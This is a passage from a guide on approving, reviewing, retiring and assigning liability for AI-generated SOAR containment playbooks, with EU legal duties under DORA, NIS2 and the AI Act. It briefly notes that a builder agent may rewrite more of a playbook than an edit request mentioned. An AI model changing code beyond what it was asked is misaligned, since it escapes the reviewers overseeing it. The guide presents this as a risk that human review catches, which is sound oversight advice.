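| Change | Before it goes live |
|---|---|
| Wording of a message or ticket | A second person looks at the comparison of old and new code |
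| Which accounts the code selects, or when it acts | A second engineer reviews it, and the team repeats all the tests on fresh alerts |
| A wider automation rule | The same, with alerts of the newly included types |
| New or wider permissions | An identity administrator outside the SOC agrees |
| A new model or new instructions in an AI step | The team compares verdicts on saved alerts with known answers |
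| A vendor's update to a playbook it supplies | The team reviews it, or keeps containment behind an approval gate until it has |
| A changed API or alert format, with the code untouched | The team repeats the saved tests, and the old approval stands if they pass |

Existing playbooks don't need to be approved again when the builder agent gets a new model, because their code stays the same. The new model matters the next time someone asks the agent for an edit, because the agent may rewrite more than the request mentioned. The reviewer therefore has to compare the whole file with the previous version.

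Some products can change a playbook after it has been activated. With these products, the rule works only if the customer can hold back updates. A customer who can't do that can still limit the playbook's credentials or use a gateway, since neither depends on the playbook's code.

If an attack leaves no time for a second review, the engineer on call can approve a change alone, but the team reverses it if nobody else reviews it the next working day. Sentinel's enhanced alert triggers can't expire by themselves, so the reversal needs a calendar entry that names the person responsible.

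### Periodic review and retirement

In the executive version of its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that SOAR is not a "set and forget" tool and calls for continual adjustment and testing, but it sets no interval for reviewing playbooks. A reasonable starting point is every three months for playbooks that restrict anything and once a year for the rest. With 20 playbooks in the first group at two hours per review and 80 in the second at half an hour, the reviews would take 200 hours a year, or about five working weeks.

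At each review, the owner reruns the saved tests, checks what share of the playbook's actions followed false positives, goes through its exceptions and permissions, and confirms that it still has a purpose. A long time without a run isn't enough reason to retire a playbook, because one for ransomware may go years before its first real alert. If a playbook has no owner, the team should switch it off until somebody takes it over.

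Deleting the code first is a mistake, because the credentials and the restrictions would remain. A safer order is:

1. Disconnect the playbook from its alerts, deactivate it, and let running jobs finish.
2. List the accounts and machines it still restricts, and have an analyst decide on each.
3. Check whether any other playbook uses its credentials.
4. If none does, delete the application in Entra ID and the accounts in the other systems, then the Integration Profiles.
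5. Try the old secret, and confirm that Entra ID refuses it.
6. Archive the code, approvals and run records, and mark the playbook as retired in the inventory.

### Guidance from governments and OWASP

No government guidance on SIEM and SOAR appears to address playbooks written by AI. The closest is a set of documents that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2025. CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation* offers these documents to organisations buying the platforms. Their advice, which isn't binding by itself, is to have an accountable System Owner who authorises changes to the platform and sits on the organisation's change control board. They don't specify whether each new playbook counts as such a change. The cautious reading is that a new containment playbook does, because it can disrupt a business as much as a new firewall rule can.

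*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, is voluntary guidance for most organisations. It uses "playbooks" to mean steps for people to perform, so its remarks about playbooks don't apply to generated code, but its other recommendations do. It recommends that organisations record the actions they take during an investigation, protect the integrity and origin of those records, and let only authorised staff see them, because the records can name people who may have done something wrong. It also lists recording and tracking changes as a desired outcome.

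In the document's graded advice, automatic containment is only something to "consider", while letting staff choose and carry out containment by hand, instead of or alongside automation, is a full recommendation. A SOC whose analysts can contain an account only through a playbook would not meet that recommendation.

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft NIST concept paper from February, invited comments until 2 April on topics including auditing and non-repudiation, which means proving who did something so that they can't later deny it. A November conference listing for Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and says NIST's next steps will be covered. A vendor therefore can't yet claim to comply with a finished NIST standard from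 this work.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list, which has no legal force, includes misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, cascading failures, and people trusting an agent too much. It applies well to builder agents and AI steps, but general software security standards are more useful for a finished playbook without an AI step, because such a playbook is ordinary code.

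### Duties under EU law

Three EU laws can bind organisations that use playbooks, and none of them mentions playbooks by name.

**DORA** is the most specific. This regulation on digital resilience has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their information systems in a controlled way. A playbook is software, so Article 9 fairly clearly covers new versions. The detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 also require those who approve a change to be independent of those who develop and implement it, and require firms to protect logs against tampering. At a bank, the engineer who approved version 5 alone would probably have broken these rules. It is less clear whether a playbook also makes a "change" each time it disables an account. Treating this as routine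 access control seems more natural, since nobody could test and approve every lockout in advance.

**NIS2** is a directive, so it applies through national laws, which can differ. It covers many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Article 21 requires measures for incident handling, access control and secure maintenance of systems, but doesn't prescribe how to log or approve automation. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 is more detailed but covers only certain digital businesses, including cloud providers and companies that run security operations for others. These businesses have to protect logs from unauthorised changes and follow change procedures. If an emergency prevents them from following those procedures, they have to document the result of the change and why they couldn't follow them. An outsourced SOC may therefore have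 stricter written duties than the company that hires it.

NIS2 can also apply to damage caused by a playbook, because the directive's definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker. If a playbook locks out 1,200 employees and severely disrupts an essential service, the organisation may have to send its authority an early warning within 24 hours.

**The AI Act** is the hardest to apply. A builder agent and an AI step are both very likely AI systems under the Act. A finished playbook that follows fixed rules probably isn't, because it infers nothing when it runs. But the Act's recitals exclude systems based on rules that people alone have defined, and a model wrote the playbook's rules. Courts have not yet settled how that wording applies to generated code.

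The Act's duties on logging and human oversight mostly apply to high-risk systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Safety components of critical infrastructure count as high-risk, but the recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity, so most security playbooks are probably not high-risk. An AI step that evaluates employees' behaviour to find insider threats may be an exception, because the Act lists some systems for monitoring workers as high-risk.

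The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the categories above. An organisation that thinks it has a high-risk system should check the date in the current consolidated text.

### Who answers for a harmful run

Inside the company, people should be responsible for the decisions they made. The author is responsible for what the request included and left out, the reviewer for the checks, and the activator for putting that version on live alerts. The owner is responsible for everything after that, including an API change that nobody noticed, but this is fair only if the owner is allowed to switch the playbook off. NIST recommends documenting such roles in policy and giving people the authority to carry them out.

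In John Doerr's case, one engineer wrote, reviewed and activated the playbook, so all three lines name the same person. The manager who let one person hold all three roles is also at fault, because that made the mistake easy, and the next engineer would probably have made it too. The night analyst who saw ticket 30417 and assumed the playbook was right had much less chance to prevent it.

When a playbook causes harm, an employee who misses a salary payment or a customer who loses a service will generally turn to the company, not the engineer. Regulators do the same, and under DORA and NIS2 it is no defence that an agent wrote the playbook. DORA makes a financial firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing its technology risk, and the firm stays fully responsible when it uses outside suppliers. NIS2 requires management bodies to approve and oversee security measures, and lets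 national law hold them liable for breaches.

A vendor's obligations depend mainly on the contract. Microsoft's application card describes customers' analysts as the "ultimate decision-makers" and tells users to verify the output. Microsoft would therefore probably blame the customer for a playbook the customer approved, although the card is not a contract. The vendor's position is weaker if its update changed a working playbook or its software bypassed an approval gate. To argue either, the customer needs the version history and run records.

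The Australian Signals Directorate advises customers of outsourced services to pay special attention to how the contract divides responsibility and liability. NIST wants contracts to specify who may act on the customer's behalf, for instance by shutting down a service to contain an attack. A buyer of a builder agent can ask for similar terms, which should cover notice before the vendor changes a playbook, access to complete logs, and compensation for damage caused by changes the customer never approved.

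The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts a little more pressure on vendors. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data. A company that loses a day's revenue because a playbook disabled its staff accounts would still have to rely on its contract with the vendor.
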